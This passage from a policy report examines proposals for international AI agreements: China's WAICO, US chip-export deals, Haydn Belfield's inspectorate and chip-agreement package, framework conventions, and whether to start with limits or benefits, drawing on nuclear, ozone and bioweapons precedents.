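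American politics could change before Trump's views do. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, though she does not speak for a majority. A serious accident might also change opinion in both capitals, but relying on one would mean accepting the harm the agreement is supposed to prevent.

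### What countries already get, and what they give in return

China's main offer to other governments is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the founding agreement in July 2026 (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Its aims include wider access to AI technologies and services (RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026)), and China's foreign ministry says it will focus on practical help for developing countries.

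None of these aims involves limiting anyone's AI training, so WAICO is closer to general benefit-sharing than to the access model. It shows that an offer of help can attract dozens of governments within months. But most of the founders have no frontier developers to restrain, and governments can easily accept an offer that requires little of them. If China later asked members to adopt safety rules in return for its help, some might reasonably object that they had joined on different terms.

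The United States has come closer to the access model, because other countries want American-designed chips and cannot easily make their own. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could have bought AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could have bought almost none. Every other country would have had a quota of about 50,000 advanced chips up to 2027. A government could have doubled its quota by bringing its export controls and technology security into line with American policy.

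The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it, and turned to separate deals. That month the United Arab Emirates promised to align its national security regulations with those of the United States, stop American chips from reaching other countries, and finance data centres in the United States at least as large as the ones it built at home. In return, it could plan one of the world's largest computing campuses. A 2026 headline in MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* linked a further relaxation of the chip curbs to Emirati support in the conflict with Iran.

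| Benefit | Who offers it | What it asks in return |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates | United States | Protection against smuggling, regulations in line with American ones, and investment in the United States |
| Nvidia's H200 chips for approved Chinese buyers | United States | A licence for each sale, and a quarter of the proceeds for the American government |
| Cooperation on AI supply chains through a group called Pax Silica | United States | Help in securing those supply chains |
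| Training and technical help through WAICO | China | Membership |

These bargains show that governments will accept conditions to get chips. Before Microsoft invested in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 said it was removing Chinese equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese firms. But the conditions concern who gets the chips rather than what the owner trains on them. The American government could add a training limit to its export licences without negotiating a treaty, although importers would ask why the limit did not apply to American companies.

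The short life of the 2025 rule shows a weakness in such deals. A government might spend years passing the laws Washington asked for, only to find that a new administration had changed the terms. A treaty is harder to set up but also harder to abandon, which makes the access it promises more valuable.

Offering chips to China may also give the United States little influence. Bessent says China has ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip it is allowed to buy, because it is trying to develop its own. China might still accept the best American chips, which nobody has offered it. But Beijing has learned from years of restrictions not to rely on American suppliers, and a government has little reason to make concessions for a benefit it can do without.

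Private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also limit the use of their models in China. If a treaty offered China access to frontier models as a reward, the American government would have to persuade or compel the companies that own the models to allow it.

### An inspectorate, a chip agreement and an allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge combines the two approaches in four institutions. The first is national regulation. Before a training run above a compute threshold, a company would have to notify its government and show that the run was acceptably safe. It would also have to protect the model from theft, report how it used its data centres, and let independent testers examine the model before release. The threshold would start at about 10^26 FLOP and rise over time so that the rules covered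 only a few models, whereas MAGIC would lower its threshold.

The second institution is an International AI Agency. Like the atomic energy agency, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and check that countries use it safely. It would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, first by comparing their tests, then by setting common standards, and eventually by auditing data centres. Jurisdictional certification checks whether a state regulates its companies properly, whereas Belfield's agency would monitor the companies and their computing clusters directly.

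A Secure Chips Agreement would supply the incentive. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the agency found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly bars members from exporting nuclear material and equipment to countries without the proper inspections.

Suppose Saudi Arabia wanted 100,000 of the latest chips. It would pass the safety laws, register the data centre and let auditors check randomly chosen racks for tampering. If the agency was satisfied, the sale could go ahead. If a Saudi company then trained a large model in secret, the members would stop further sales until the government corrected the violation.

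If Saudi Arabia were cut off from new chips, the ones it already had would still work. Belfield argues that chips go out of date too quickly for anyone to stockpile them for long. If each generation were twice as fast as the last and arrived every two years, a country cut off for four years would have chips a quarter as fast as the newest. That would hurt a company competing at the frontier, but a government that needed only one dangerous training run could complete it with the chips it had. Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would prevent this, if countries agreed to buy them.

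The chip agreement would need only a few founding countries, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the important steps in chip production. A first registry of chips could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

The fourth institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would train frontier models together. Belfield compares it with a purely private project and a purely American one on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second on security, behind the American project, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

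Belfield argues that the United States should include its allies because they could contribute chips, researchers and electricity, and share the cost of training, which he expects to reach $10–100 billion for a single run within a decade. If the United States excluded them, they could in theory build a rival project with Dutch chipmaking machines, East Asian factories and Canadian power. Belfield concedes that this threat is weak, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection.

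One combination would give most countries chips in return for accepting inspections, and would also give close allies a share in frontier research. This would suit chip importers and middle-sized powers well, but it would give the other members much less leverage over the United States, which designs the chips and would lead the project.

China would be left out of most of what Belfield proposes. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and thinks the agency would probably start without China too. He answers the charge that this is hostile by saying that current export controls already deny China the best chips, while his agreement would at least let it obtain them by accepting inspections. That is an improvement only if China believes the offer, and an inspectorate made up entirely of American allies would have trouble convincing it.

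The package would also do little to satisfy anyone who thinks frontier training should stop. It regulates training runs and could lead to a requirement for approval, but it sets no upper limit on them, and the allied project would aim to build increasingly capable systems. A government worried mainly about spies and terrorists could support the package, but one worried about losing control of AI might think it increases that risk.

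By late 2026, governments had gone furthest with the chip controls. The United States had tightened them in November, and Congress was close to requiring that exported chips report their location. Nobody had created the agency that would decide who had earned access. Until it exists, a country that wants chips has to satisfy the American government, which may grant or refuse them for reasons unrelated to safety.

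### Starting with a framework convention

If governments cannot agree on detailed limits now, they could begin with a framework convention. This type of treaty states common aims and creates a procedure for adding detailed agreements, called protocols, later. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have examined this option for AI, as have Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues. A state can join the framework without accepting every protocol, so more governments may be willing to sign at the start.

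A framework for AI might set up a scientific panel, a yearly meeting and a common way of reporting incidents. One protocol could then limit training, and another could create a joint laboratory. If the two were independent, a government could join the laboratory without accepting the limits. To prevent this, drafters would have to say in the framework itself that only states bound by the first protocol could join the second.

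Past framework treaties have led to binding limits at very different speeds. Governments signed a framework on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. They signed the climate framework in 1992 and adopted its first protocol with binding targets, the Kyoto Protocol, in 1997. It took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified it. Training compute is growing fivefold a year. At that rate, after a five-year wait like the one before Kyoto, models would be trained with more than 3,000 times as much compute as at the start.

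The Council of Europe's convention is also a framework, but it excludes defence, which makes it a poor starting point for limits on the most dangerous systems. A new agreement between the United States and China, perhaps growing out of their dialogue, would start with fewer members and a more relevant subject. But it might never get past general promises, since a framework lets governments claim progress while they postpone the hard decisions.

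### Limits first or benefits first?

People who favour an international agreement disagree about where to begin. Some want governments to agree now on red lines, meaning things that no developer may do, and then create an inspectorate. They argue mainly that the world has plenty of research but too little enforcement, and that another laboratory would not stop a company that ignored its findings. A public laboratory built from scratch would probably be two or three model generations behind the leading companies, and merging those companies into one project would be much harder than creating a regulator. Governments busy building a laboratory might also put off more important decisions.

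The alternative is to start with something governments want. The leading powers have so far refused limits, and most other countries think they have little to gain by accepting them. A joint laboratory would give governments a reason to join, and its members would get used to working together. But the threat of losing access to the laboratory could not deter anyone until it existed. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator began work in 1957. If an AI laboratory took as long, a treaty that relied on it for enforcement would have no effective penalty for the first four years.

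The history of the nuclear regime, which supporters of red lines sometimes cite as a precedent, only partly supports their case, because the institution and its benefits came before the red line. As Belfield notes, the International Atomic Energy Agency began in 1957, about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It started with an offer to share technology and a few limited inspections. Much broader inspections came in the early 1970s, after states had promised not to build the bomb.

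Supplying nuclear technology before agreeing on limits also did harm. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor it had received before suppliers insisted on inspections. An AI laboratory that shared model weights before negotiating limits could repeat the mistake, and it would be harder to correct, because a copied model needs no spare parts or fuel that the supplier could withhold.

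The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of banning weapons before agreeing on inspections. States tried to add inspections later, but American drug companies lobbied against them in the 1990s because they feared for their trade secrets, and the negotiations collapsed in 2001. AI companies have trade secrets at least as valuable, so an AI treaty that postponed inspections might never get them.

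The ozone agreement is probably the most encouraging precedent for combining the two approaches. The countries that used most of the chemicals accepted limits first. China and India stayed out until members agreed in 1990 to cover poorer countries' costs, and both joined within two years. An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. The United States and China would accept limits because each feared the other's programme, and other countries would join in return for computing time or help with regulation. Members could provide those benefits using existing data centres and staff, before a joint laboratory had produced anything.

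Even then, the United States and China would have to agree on who moves first, which the United States and the Soviet Union failed to do over the Baruch Plan. American officials now say they cannot trust China to keep a promise, while people close to the Chinese government want the United States to regulate its own companies before serious talks begin. Small matching steps would require less trust from either side. For example, each government could require its companies to report training runs above the same threshold, starting on the same day, and then let the other check a few of its largest data centres.
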